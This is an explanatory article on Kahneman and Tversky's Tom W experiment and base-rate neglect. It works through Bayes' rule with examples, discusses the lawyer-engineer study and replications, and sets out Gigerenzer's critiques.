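# The Tom W problem: predicting by resemblance instead of base rates

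## The experiment and the correct calculation

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, devised the Tom W problem in the early 1970s to see how people combine a description of one person with what they know about the group he comes from. Graduate students read a short character sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked the subjects he might be studying from most to least likely. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky reported that the students ranked the subjects by how well Tom matched the stereotype of each, and almost ignored how many people study each one. The result became a standard example of base-rate neglect, which means giving the known size of a category less weight than the rules of probability require. Psychologists still argue over how much the result shows. It also matters in practice, because a forecast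 about a new company or the dangers of AI can fit a familiar story without being probable.

In the main task, participants ranked nine fields of study "in order of the likelihood" that Tom W., a graduate student, was now in each of them. Their only information about him was a six-sentence description. According to it, Tom is very intelligent but not truly creative. He likes order and systems in which every detail has its place. His writing is dull and mechanical, apart from the occasional bad pun or flash of science-fiction imagination. He badly wants to be competent. He has little feeling for other people and does not enjoy their company. He is self-centred but has a deep moral sense.

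Most readers think of a computer scientist, and Kahneman meant them to. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls writing the sketch overnight in an office in Eugene, Oregon. He wanted a character who would fit the small fields well and the large ones badly. The first colleague to arrive that morning was Robyn Dawes, a sophisticated statistician who distrusted intuitive judgement. Dawes read the question and tentatively guessed, "computer scientist?" He had not thought of base rates, but saw his mistake as soon as Kahneman mentioned them.

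### Three groups and nine fields

Kahneman and Tversky used three separate groups, so nobody who judged likelihood also judged similarity or estimated the size of the fields.

One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, guessed what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were enrolled in each field. Another 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to "the typical graduate student" in each. Both groups were paid volunteers who answered a notice in a student newspaper at the University of Oregon.

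The predictions came from 114 graduate students in psychology at three major American universities. Kahneman later wrote that all of them had taken several statistics courses. They read the same sketch and learned that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests. In a projective test, a person interprets something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, and the psychologist infers character traits from the answers. The students then ranked the nine fields by likelihood, with 1 for the most likely.

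The table gives the averages for each group. A low rank means a closer resemblance or a likelier field.

| Field | Estimated base rate (%) | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business administration | 15 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Computer science | 7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Humanities and education | 20 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Law | 9 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Library science | 3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
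| Medicine | 8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Social science and social work | 17 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

(The Oregon Research Institute had issued an earlier version, Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, with the same averages but with the sizes of the two smaller groups the other way round. Nothing in the analysis depends on which is right.)

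The two columns of ranks are nearly the same, with no field differing by more than 0.7 of a rank. If the psychology students had allowed even modestly for size, the large fields would have ranked higher for likelihood than for similarity, and the small ones lower. Library science, the smallest field, does fall from 4.2 to 4.7, but humanities and education, the largest, also falls, from 7.2 to 7.6, while law rises. Shifts this small between two different groups of people are probably noise, and they do not show a correction for size.

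Kahneman and Tversky summarised the table with two correlations. A correlation ranges from 1, when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls. Judged likelihood had a correlation of .97 with similarity and −.65 with estimated base rate, the latter after they had inverted the ranks so that a high number meant a likely field. Both correlations were calculated from averages for the nine fields. Averaging hides disagreement between individuals, so the .97 does not mean that each student ranked the fields in order of similarity.

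The negative figure needs some care too. Kahneman had built the sketch to fit small fields, so anyone who ranked by similarity alone was bound to produce a negative correlation with size. With a sketch that suited a large field, the same habit could have produced a positive one. (In his Nobel lecture of 2002, Kahneman attaches the −.65 to similarity and base rates instead of likelihood and base rates. The averages in the table give roughly −.6 for either pair.)

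More than 95% of the 114 students ranked computer science as a likelier field for Tom W than humanities and education. Yet the 69 people who estimated the fields' sizes thought humanities and education had almost three times as many students, and Kahneman and Tversky thought their respondents surely knew that it was much larger.

### What Bayes' rule requires

A ranking can put a small field above a large one and still be correct. Whether it is correct depends on two quantities.

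The base rate of a field is the share of all graduate students who are in it. The ratio of two fields' base rates gives the prior odds, which are the odds that Tom is in one field rather than the other before we take his description into account. With estimated base rates of 7% and 20%, the prior odds of computer science against humanities and education are 7 to 20, or roughly 1 to 3.

The other quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one possibility is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the evidence is the sketch, so the ratio is how many times more often a psychologist would write such a sketch about a future computer scientist than about a future student of humanities or education.

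Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, joins the two by multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

A head count makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose that out of 1,000 graduate students, 70 study computer science and 200 study humanities or education, and that the sketch fits 40% of the computer scientists and 20% of the humanities and education students, a likelihood ratio of 2. Then it fits 28 computer scientists and 40 students of humanities or education. Tom is more likely to be one of the 40, even though the sketch is twice as likely to fit a computer scientist. The odds that he studies computer science rather than humanities or education are 7/20 × 2 = 0.7.

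If the sketch fit only 10% of the students of humanities and education, the ratio would be 4. It would still fit 28 computer scientists but only 20 of the others, so the odds would be 7/20 × 4 = 1.4 in favor of computer science. Computer science should rank above humanities and education if the sketch is more than 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.9, times as probable for a computer scientist as for a student of humanities and education, and below it if the ratio is smaller.

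Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*). If we count only these two fields and use the estimated base rates, the probability of computer science is 26% without the sketch. A ratio of 2 raises it to 41%, and a ratio of 4 raises it to 58%.

These results depend on the guesses of 69 people in Oregon, which were far from accurate. Kahneman and Tversky remarked that the actual odds against computer science were "considerably higher" than 3 to 1. The closest official figures count degrees awarded, not students enrolled, but they give an idea of how much higher. *Master's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions, by field of study* (2018), from the US National Center for Education Statistics, lists 1,588 master's degrees in computer and information sciences for 1970–71 and 87,666 in education. That is about 55 to 1, even without counting humanities degrees. Computer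 science accounted for less than 1% of all master's degrees that year, whereas the volunteers had guessed that it had 7% of students.

Someone solving the puzzle today should start from quite different odds. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Graduate Enrollment and Degrees 2025* (2025) counts 52,796 new graduate students in mathematics and computer sciences at responding American institutions in autumn 2024, compared with 54,414 in education and 20,195 in arts and humanities. The prior odds against computer science have shrunk to about 1.4 to 1, although the categories do not match the old ones exactly because mathematics is now grouped with computing.

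| Source of the prior odds | Probability of computer science at a ratio of 2 | At a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed to put it ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' estimates, early 1970s | 41% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Master's degrees, 1970–71 (education only) | 3% | 7% | 55 |
| New enrolment, autumn 2024 (with mathematics) | 59% | 74% | 1.4 |

So the same six sentences, read the same way, support opposite rankings in different years. "Computer scientist" is a much better guess about Tom now than when Kahneman wrote the description.

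Kahneman later gave a worked example of his own, which sets computer science against all other fields together. Suppose 3% of graduate students are in computer science, and the sketch is 4 times as probable for a student there as for a student elsewhere. The prior odds are 3 to 97. Multiplying by 4 makes them 12 to 97, and 12 ÷ 109 is 11%. The sketch has nearly quadrupled the probability, and Tom is still very probably not a computer scientist. With a base rate of 80% and the same ratio of 4, the answer would be 94.1%. (It is tempting to multiply the percentage itself by 4. That comes close when the base rate is tiny, but from 80% it leads to 320%, which is why the rule works on odds.)

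### Why the ranking counts as an error

This arithmetic does not yet show that the psychology students were wrong. Nobody asked them for a likelihood ratio, and one cannot be calculated from the similarity ranks. The mean ranks, 2.1 for computer science and 7.2 for humanities and education, show that Tom seems much more like a typical computer science student, but not how many times more common such a description is among computer science students. A student who thought the sketch was accurate and highly revealing could have put the ratio at 10, for example. Given the volunteers' base rates, that student would have been right to rank computer science well above humanities and education.

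Kahneman and Tversky therefore needed to know what the respondents thought of the evidence. After the ranking task, they asked them how often someone could correctly pick a student's field as first choice among the nine, given various kinds of information. The median estimate was 23% for predictions from projective tests and 53% for predictions from what high school seniors said about their interests and plans.

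The respondents estimated that predictions based on projective tests would be right about 23% of the time. On the estimated base rates, always answering "humanities and education" would be right about 20% of the time, so the tests added about three percentage points over having no information about the person. Random guessing among the nine fields would be right only about 11% of the time.

Weak evidence should move a prediction only a little way from the base rates, because the likelihood ratio shrinks as trust in the evidence falls. The sketch in the earlier example would fit 40% of computer scientists and 10% of students of humanities and education, a ratio of 4. Suppose there is an even chance that the test results had nothing to do with Tom's real character, and that in that case the psychologist would have written the same sketch about 20% of students, whatever they went on to study.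 The probability of the sketch is then 30% for a computer scientist, halfway between 40% and 20%, and 15% for a student of humanities or education, halfway between 10% and 20%. The ratio drops to 2, which makes humanities and education the more likely field again.

The respondents had good reasons to doubt the sketch. Kahneman and Tversky point out that projective tests were notoriously poor measures of personality, so Tom may never have been as compulsive or aloof as the sketch describes. He could also have changed since high school. Kahneman's answer to the puzzle is therefore to start with the base rates and adjust them only slightly, lowering the probabilities of the large fields and raising those of the small ones. The 114 students instead ranked the two largest fields last.

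On the comparison that Kahneman and Tversky single out, the respondents' expected hit rate of 23% is weaker evidence of error than it first appears. Suppose the base rate for computer science is 7%, as estimated, and the sketch is 4 times as probable there as in any other field. The probability of computer science is then 23%, and that of humanities and education is 17%. A respondent who held this view could expect to be right only 23% of the time and still rank computer science first without breaking any rule of probability. The hit rate is also an average for a type of test, so an occasional sketch could be unusually revealing.

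The rest of the ranking is harder to defend. Library science, with an estimated 3% of students, has a mean likelihood rank of 4.7, far ahead of humanities and education at 7.6. That order is right only if the sketch is more than 6.7 times as probable for a student of library science as for a student of humanities and education. People who think projective tests are barely more accurate than a blind guess have no good reason to assume such a ratio. If the respondents knew the true enrolments better than the volunteers did, computer science also needed a far larger ratio to justify its rank.

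The 1972 version of the study gives further evidence of how the students regarded the sketch. Straight after the ranking, Kahneman and Tversky told them that Tom was at a school of education, training to teach handicapped children, and asked for a brief theory of how his personality had led him there. An easy answer was that the tests had got Tom wrong, but only 24% mentioned the possibility. Most explanations cited Tom's deep moral sense or his drive for competence, and others said he was avoiding threats or seeking out people he could feel superior to. The request encouraged such answers, because asking how his personality had led to his career took the personality as given. Even so, these were trained psychologists with a low opinion of projective tests, and three-quarters of them did not question the sketch.

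## The case that people predict by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky explained the Tom W rankings by a *representativeness heuristic*. People using this rule of thumb judge how likely a case is to belong to a category from how closely it resembles a typical member. Tom W alone is weak evidence for this general claim about prediction. The rankings correlated negatively with base rates because of the choice of sketch, and Tom may also have been peculiar in some way.

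### Five sketches and a student called Don

A second study in the 1973 paper removes most of this difficulty, though Kahneman and Tversky ran it mainly to test something else. They used five new sketches of ninth-grade boys (about fourteen years old), each supposedly written by a school counsellor after a single interview. For each boy, 69 people ranked the nine fields by how similar he was to their image of a typical student in that field. They then estimated how many students each field had. These estimates are the base rates used for Tom W, so the people who supplied them had just been thinking about stereotypes, though not about Tom. Another 105 people heard that the boys were now first-year graduate students and ranked the fields by how likely each boy was to be in them.

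| Field most often ranked likeliest | Estimated base rate of that field (%) | Correlation of likelihood with similarity | Correlation of likelihood with base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 | .93 | .33 |
| Computer science | 7 | .96 | −.35 |
| Medicine | 8 | .92 | .27 |
| Library science | 3 | .88 | −.03 |
| Business administration | 15 | .88 | .62 |

Judged likelihood followed similarity for all five boys, but its correlation with base rates depended on whether the fields that suited the boy happened to be large. The same respondents, doing the same task, produced a correlation of .62 for the future businessman and −.35 for the future computer scientist, so the .62 doesn't show that they were using base rates.

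The table does not rule out a small correction for field size. A correlation of .88 leaves more than a fifth of the variation in the average ranks unexplained, and an allowance for base rates could explain some of it. Kahneman and Tversky most wanted to know whether people would make a larger allowance when they had reason to distrust the sketches. They told 55 of the respondents that students like them got about 55% of such predictions right, and told the other 50 that the figure was about 27%, which is not much better than naming the largest field every time.

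The figures affected people's confidence but had no clear effect on how closely their rankings matched the base rates. On average, people who had heard 55% gave their first choices a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 56% for people who had heard 27%. To compare the rankings, Kahneman and Tversky averaged the rank each respondent gave each field over the five boys, then correlated those averages with the base rates. The mean correlation was .13 in the 55% group and .16 in the 27% group, a difference well within what chance would produce.

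This test is weaker than it looks, because the respondents only half believed the figures. The stated accuracy differed by 28 points, but their confidence differed by only 14. Still, Kahneman and Tversky point out that only people who expect to be right every time can justifiably ignore base rates, so anyone who expects to be wrong almost half the time should rely on them quite heavily.

After the five sketches, the respondents judged a student called Don, knowing only that he had taken part in the original study and was now in graduate school. For Don, the correlation between likelihood and base rate was .74. The respondents evidently knew which fields were large and used that knowledge when they had nothing else to go on. This result also counts against the idea that people simply took "likelihood" to mean similarity, because they answered the same question by ranking fields by size when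 they had no description to compare with a stereotype.

### Thirty engineers or seventy

The Tom W respondents were not told how large the fields were, and without a likelihood ratio there was no exact answer to compare theirs with. The lawyer-engineer study, the paper's best-known experiment after Tom W, solves both problems.

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, all successful, and had written a short description of each. Another 86 people read the same story with the numbers reversed. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred. Half of each group gave the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who takes no interest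 in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The question about Jack repeated the number of engineers, and the instructions promised a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

Nobody knows how much more often such a description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. The design makes that unnecessary. Call the unknown likelihood ratio *R*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are:

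*with 70 engineers: 70/30 × R*

*with 30 engineers: 30/70 × R*

Both groups read the same words, so *R* is the same in both lines. Dividing the first line by the second cancels *R* and leaves (70/30) ÷ (30/70), which is 49/9, or about 5.44. The odds in the group with 70 engineers should therefore be about 5.44 times those in the group with 30, whatever the description.

Suppose a description fits 60% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. Among 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 18 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the probability that the man is an engineer is 56%. Among 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 42 engineers and 6 lawyers, so the probability is 88%. The odds increase by a factor of 5.44, from 18:14 to 42:6. A description that pointed more strongly to an engineer would raise both probabilities but leave that factor unchanged.

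The average answer was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. If 50% was correct for the first group, the correct answer for the second was about 84%, because the odds should have been 5.44 times as high. The odds implied by the respondents' averages were only 1.22 times as high.

The 84% figure assumes an answer of 50% for every description. The required shift is smaller near either end of the scale, so an answer of 90% should rise only to 98%. If the answers to the five descriptions had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correct average for the other group would have been 77%. The five-point difference is far too small on either calculation. Kahneman and Tversky also compared the median answers for each description, and every shift was closer to zero than to the correct size. The five-point difference was statistically significant, however, so the base rates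 had some effect.

One of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. Dick is 30, married and childless, able and highly motivated, likely to do well in his field, and popular with his colleagues. None of this separates engineers from lawyers, so *R* is 1 and the answer should be the base rate, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both. Kahneman and Tversky then asked about a man chosen at random, with no description, and the medians were 30% and 70%.

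This contrast is probably the best evidence in the paper for resemblance in particular. If people merely gave too much weight to good evidence, Dick's description would have done no harm, because they could see that it was worthless. But Dick looks as much like an engineer as like a lawyer, and someone who judges by resemblance will therefore say 50%. (Some people may say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. They did not say it about the man with no description, though, and they had even less idea about him.)

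Kahneman and Tversky's theory applies only when people have a stereotype for each outcome. When people have none, Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to affect their predictions. For instance, people have no clear picture of the student who wins a fellowship. They think of a cutoff on a scale of ability, and use the share of students who win to decide where to put it. Kahneman and Tversky also expected very high or very low base rates to have some effect even when stereotypes are clear.

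### Predicting grades

Judging by resemblance should also make people's forecasts too extreme, a mistake that has nothing to do with the size of categories. Suppose a counsellor calls a new student intelligent, well-read and hard-working, and the description is more impressive than 90% of those written about his classmates. A sensible forecast would put his grades nearer the middle of the class than the top 10%, because the counsellor could be wrong and a lot can happen in a year. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean.

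Kahneman and Tversky asked some people to rate how impressive descriptions of students were and others to predict the students' grades, both in percentiles. The predictions should have been less spread out than the ratings. For five-adjective descriptions, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 25.7 points for ratings and 24.0 for predictions. For paragraph-length reports, it was 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was significant. It seems that people who read an outstanding description predicted outstanding grades.

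In another experiment, three groups saw the same ten percentile scores and predicted each student's grade average. The first group was told that the scores were the students' class standings in grades, so they only had to convert one scale to another. The second was told that the scores came from a test of "mental concentration" whose results changed with mood and sleep, and the third that they came from a test of humour. The second group's predictions were just as extreme as the first group's, while the third group's were more moderate.

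Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference by saying that a high score for concentration resembles high achievement, even if the test is unreliable, whereas a good sense of humour does not. The humour result may have a simpler explanation, because that group read in its instructions that such scores could not predict grades with high accuracy. The concentration group got no warning as direct.

The error also appeared outside the laboratory. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates for officer training. They knew from research that their predictions correlated only .20 to .40 with results. Their forecasts had virtually the same distribution as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures. Forecasts that weak should have stayed much closer to the average.

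### Attribute substitution

In the early 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky described what people do but said little about the mental process. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed a process they called attribute substitution. When a person has to judge something difficult, such as a probability, an easier, related judgement, such as a resemblance, comes to mind at once. The person gives that as the answer, usually without noticing the switch.

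In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2002) argues that the same process also explains errors that have nothing to do with probability. In one survey, students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to .66 when the dating question came first. Apparently, that question brought to mind their feelings about dating, which they then used in place of a judgement of life as a whole.

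The restatement also explains why training in statistics did so little for the psychology students. Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which judges resemblance, from slow, deliberate thinking, which could correct that judgment. The students knew the rule about base rates, but nothing prompted them to think of it, because resemblance is relevant to the question, takes no effort to judge and feels right. On this account a reminder should help, and Kahneman accepts that it often does.

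Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973 that the students ranked the fields "with no regard for prior probabilities". By 2002 Kahneman considered complete neglect an unreasonably strict test of the theory, because a large enough study will always include a few people who think of the base rate. People who do think of it start from the resemblance and adjust, usually too little. He called base-rate neglect robust when people rank many outcomes, as with Tom W, but "fragile" in the lawyer-engineer study, where later experimenters got people to use base rates more by changing the task.

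A theory with two kinds of thinking can end up fitting any result, because psychologists can attribute neglect of the base rate to fast thinking and use of it to slow thinking. Kahneman denies that this is circular, arguing that psychologists know a good deal about what brings a statistical rule to mind. His defence works as long as they say in advance which version of a task will bring the rule to mind.

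The strongest support he offers comes from tasks built like Tom W, in which one group judges resemblance and another judges probability. In the most famous, respondents read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. They ranked eight statements about her present life, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of .99, and 89% of those judging probability ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Respondents to the Tom W problem can defend their answers by saying that the sketch seemed very revealing, but no description of Linda could justify that ranking.

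### Replications

No direct replication of Tom W appears to have been published. The closest is a proposal by Chan and Feldman (2024), *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper as a Registered Report, a format in which reviewers assess the methods before anyone collects data. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, they set a target of 800 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They call the part with Tom W and the five sketches a conceptual replication, meaning a looser one, because they dropped the statements about 55% and 27% accuracy, a deception they found unconvincing and unnecessary.

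Chan and Feldman do not seem to have published results. The abstract they posted with the plan mentions a sample and findings, but they based it on randomly generated data to show what the finished paper would look like, so it isn't evidence either way.

A reviewer, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, cautioned that many participants in any such attempt today may have met puzzles like these before. In a sample of 1,226 Prolific users from Dillman-Hasso's research, the average person had already completed 2,194 studies. Chan and Feldman replied that similar projects with equally experienced participants had reproduced most of the classic results.

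One of those projects covered an earlier paper by Kahneman and Tversky, *Subjective Probability* (1972), which introduced the representativeness heuristic using problems on topics such as sample size. Feldman and other colleagues gave nine of its problems to 623 people online, and eight produced the original result. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a later version of the Linda problem with 1,032 people and again found that they judged by resemblance. These studies make it more likely that Tom W would replicate, but none asked people to rank fields of study.

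The lawyer-engineer study failed to replicate in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which gave 2,058 Americans a long series of psychological tests and classic experiments, including a one-question version of the study with 30 or 70 engineers. The same people answered it twice, several weeks apart, and both times the answers depended on the base rate. This was the only failure among the 11 classic experiments that compared separate groups.

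However, the prediction that failed in Toubia and colleagues' study was that the two groups would not differ at all, which is a stricter claim than the 1973 data support. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves found a significant difference of five points, and with 2,058 people a gap that small would very probably be significant too. To contradict the original finding, the gap would have to be much closer to what Bayes' rule requires, which is a rise of 34 points for a description that the first group puts at 50%.

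## The case that the problem shows less than claimed

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, became the most persistent critic of Kahneman and Tversky's research. He and other critics do not dispute the Tom W figures, but they question how far people neglect base rates in general, whether doing so is a mistake, and whether "representativeness" explains it. Much of their evidence comes from the lawyer-engineer study, so not all of it applies to the Tom W problem.

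### Ignored or underweighted?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as counts, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the description. Many psychologists had taken the early experiments to show that people ignore base rates, and Koehler thought they had "oversold" the fallacy.

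By then Kahneman and Tversky (1996) read the evidence in much the same way. They wrote in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that people generally underweight the base rates they are given but do not ignore them. They listed several changes to the lawyer-engineer task that make people use base rates more, such as varying them from one question to the next. Even with these changes, base rates affected people's answers less than Bayes' rule requires.

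The remaining disagreement is partly about emphasis. In the original study, the average answer rose by five points when it should have risen by about 30. This can be cited as evidence that people use base rates, because the answer rose, or that they neglect them, because it rose too little. Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, found Koehler's critique persuasive but thought he might have overstated it. They wanted to keep Bayes' rule as a standard.

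Extreme base rates make it easier to see whether people use them enough. In a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, a description has to be more than 199 times as common among engineers as among lawyers for "engineer" to be the better guess, and hardly any personality sketch is that revealing. Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic used proportions like these in 2008, and most answers still followed the stereotype. But people took longer to answer when the description clashed with the numbers, and they remembered those numbers better afterwards. They seem to have noticed the base rates without giving them much weight.

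Koehler's point about experience is also open to dispute. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and were told the right answer after each one. One disease was three times as common as the other, but participants later judged what each symptom indicated as if the two were equally common. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that Gluck and Bower had described base rates as underused, not ignored, and that a later replication found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect.

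None of this settles what happened with Tom W, because the respondents received no base rates and had to think of them unprompted. Kahneman and Tversky argue that ranking tasks of this kind give the most direct evidence for prediction by resemblance, and that critics have largely not addressed them. Their conclusion that base rates are "underweighted but not ignored" applies only to those the experimenter states.

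### Drawing the descriptions from an urn

The number of engineers in a group matters to a judgement about Jack only if someone picked him from that group at random. Kahneman and Tversky told their respondents that he had been picked this way, although they had made up the descriptions. In *Presentation and Content* (1988), Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank tested what happens when people draw the descriptions themselves.

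Ninety-seven students at the University of Constance took part. About half read the original story, in which the experimenters only state that the choice was random. For the rest, the experimenter held up ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse. He folded them, dropped them into an urn and shook it. The student drew a sheet, read the description without seeing the letter, and gave the probability that the person was an engineer.

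Each student did this with six urns. Four of the six descriptions were real ones that friends of engineers and lawyers had supplied, and the other two were Jack and the uninformative Dick. (The draw was rigged. Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so that all the students judged the same six people.)

| Average over the six descriptions | Read that the choice was random | Drew the descriptions |
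|---|---|---|
| Answer with 30% engineers | 46.8% | 43.9% |
| Answer with 70% engineers | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gap between the two | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Shortfall from Bayes' rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Index of base-rate use | .35 | .63 |

The index divides the gap by the sum of the gap and the shortfall, so 0 means complete neglect of base rates and 1 means full agreement with Bayes' rule. Drawing the descriptions nearly doubled the index. The gap grew from 1.2 points to 17.8 for Dick but shrank for one of the real descriptions.

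In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) wrote that this procedure made base-rate neglect disappear. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the answers to all six descriptions still fell short of Bayes' rule, by 6.6 to 15.5 points, and that another team had found much larger shortfalls with the same design. (The smallest shortfall was actually 6.5 points, and they called all six descriptions informative, although Dick's was not.) They were right that "disappear" is too strong, since more than a third of the required shift was missing. Only one of the six shortfalls was statistically significant, compared with five among the students who just read the story, but groups of about 25 people are too small to detect a modest shortfall reliably.

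The students' own accounts give some support to both sides. Among those who only read that the choice was random, 26% said they had used resemblance alone, compared with 14% of those who drew the descriptions from an urn. In both groups, about 41% said they had started with resemblance and used the base rates only if resemblance didn't settle the matter. So more than half of those who drew the descriptions still began with resemblance. People often don't know how they reach a judgement, but the strategies these students reported matched how strongly the base rates affected their answers.

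The results for Dick are harder for Kahneman and Tversky to explain. In the original study, people gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer whatever the base rate, which seemed to be good evidence that they were judging by resemblance. Gigerenzer compared the studies that used Dick's description and found that the result depended on how many other descriptions people read. With five or six descriptions, the gap between the base-rate groups' estimates was about zero. With two it was 18 points, and when Dick came first it was between 24 and 37, nearer the 40 that Bayes' rule requires. Gigerenzer suggests that people who have just judged Jack by his hobbies and politics keep looking for similar clues when they read about Dick.

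The 37-point figure comes from only a few students, and comparisons between different studies are always imperfect. Still, people who read Dick's description first seem to use the base rates quite well. This fits the strategy the Constance students reported most often, which was to use base rates when resemblance could not settle the answer.

Subject matter also made a difference. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues told students how many matches a German football team had won in a 34-match season, and the half-time score in one of those matches, chosen at random. The students then estimated the probability that the team had won that match. Their estimates were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule, even though nobody drew anything from an urn. Football fans are used to revising their expectations at half-time. By contrast, Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a German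 television programme in which a panel guessed strangers' professions. The producers chose the guests, so a panellist who started from the most common jobs would have done badly.

Gigerenzer also found that people reason better with counts than with percentages. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, he describes working out what a positive HIV test would mean while driving to take one. Out of 10,000 German men, about 2 had the virus and would test positive, and about 50 of the others would test positive by mistake, so a man who tested positive had a 2 in 52 chance, or 4%, of having the virus. When information was given as counts, about half of the answers in his own large study were exactly right. However, the Tom W problem has no numbers to convert, so these results provide little direct evidence about it.

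Participants also have to guess what an experimenter wants. In conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant. A student who receives six sentences about Tom's character and nothing about enrolments may reasonably conclude that the task is to use the description. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that people used base rates more when the base rates came after the description, and Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found that people used them more when encouraged to think like statisticians. Van Dijk reports in *Gigerenzer's Criticism on Base-Rate Neglect Studies* that Kahneman and Tversky admitted in 1982 that research on judgement, including their own, had paid too little attention to such effects.

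This explanation probably accounts for some of the neglect, but it doesn't fit the results from the five sketches of schoolboys well. The experimenter told some respondents that predictions from the sketches are wrong about three times in four, which gave them little reason to think they were supposed to rely on the sketches. They still ranked the fields much as the other respondents did.

### Whether population shares are the right standard

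Gigerenzer objects to Tom W by name in a single sentence, pointing out that Kahneman and Tversky did not say whether they had selected the sketch at random. He developed this argument about the lawyer-engineer study, but it would also apply to Tom W.

Suppose a respondent thinks that the psychologist first picked one of the nine fields at random and then found or invented a student to suit it. The prior odds between any two fields are then 1 to 1, so Bayes' rule ranks the fields by how probable the sketch is in each, and a ranking by resemblance could be nearly correct. The respondent's suspicion would be close to the truth, since Kahneman invented Tom to fit the small fields.

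Kahneman and Tversky replied that Gigerenzer had overlooked the study of the five schoolboys, in the same paper, where the instructions mentioned random sampling and the results were the same. This is a good answer to the complaint that they left out random sampling, but a weaker one to the suggestion that people do not take such assurances seriously. In the Constance experiment, people who were given a written assurance used base rates only about a third as much as they should have.

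Even with a random draw, someone has to choose which population to use, which statisticians call the reference class. Gigerenzer noticed on his way to the HIV test that he belonged to several groups with different rates of infection, and he couldn't use Bayes' rule to decide which to start from. Tom is both a graduate student and a man. Suppose that men made up 90% of students in computer science, half of those in humanities and education, and a fifth of those in library science. Using the volunteers' estimates of the fields' sizes, the likelihood ratio needed to put computer science ahead of humanities and education would fall from 2.9 to 1.6. The ratio needed to put library science ahead of them would rise from 6.7 to about 17. A different reference class can therefore make one part of the students' ranking easier to defend and another part harder.

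In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, which addresses the whole debate, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) distinguishes between being permitted to use a base rate as one's probability and being required to. He adds that a person may have no definite probability at all.

Some statisticians deny that a single case has a probability. These frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. On their view, Tom either studies computer science or does not, and there is no probability to estimate. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the word "probability", applied to a single event, "has no meaning at all for us". Gigerenzer used this view to argue that answers to the Linda problem and the lawyer-engineer problem do not violate probability theory as such. He did not apply it to Tom W, although Tom is also a single case.

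Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, replies that people can be more or less confident about a single case, whatever frequentists call that confidence, and that it ought to follow the rules of probability. One argument for following these rules is that someone who breaks them can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone is 60% confident that Tom studies computer science and 60% confident that he does not. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he does, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if he doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever Tom studies.

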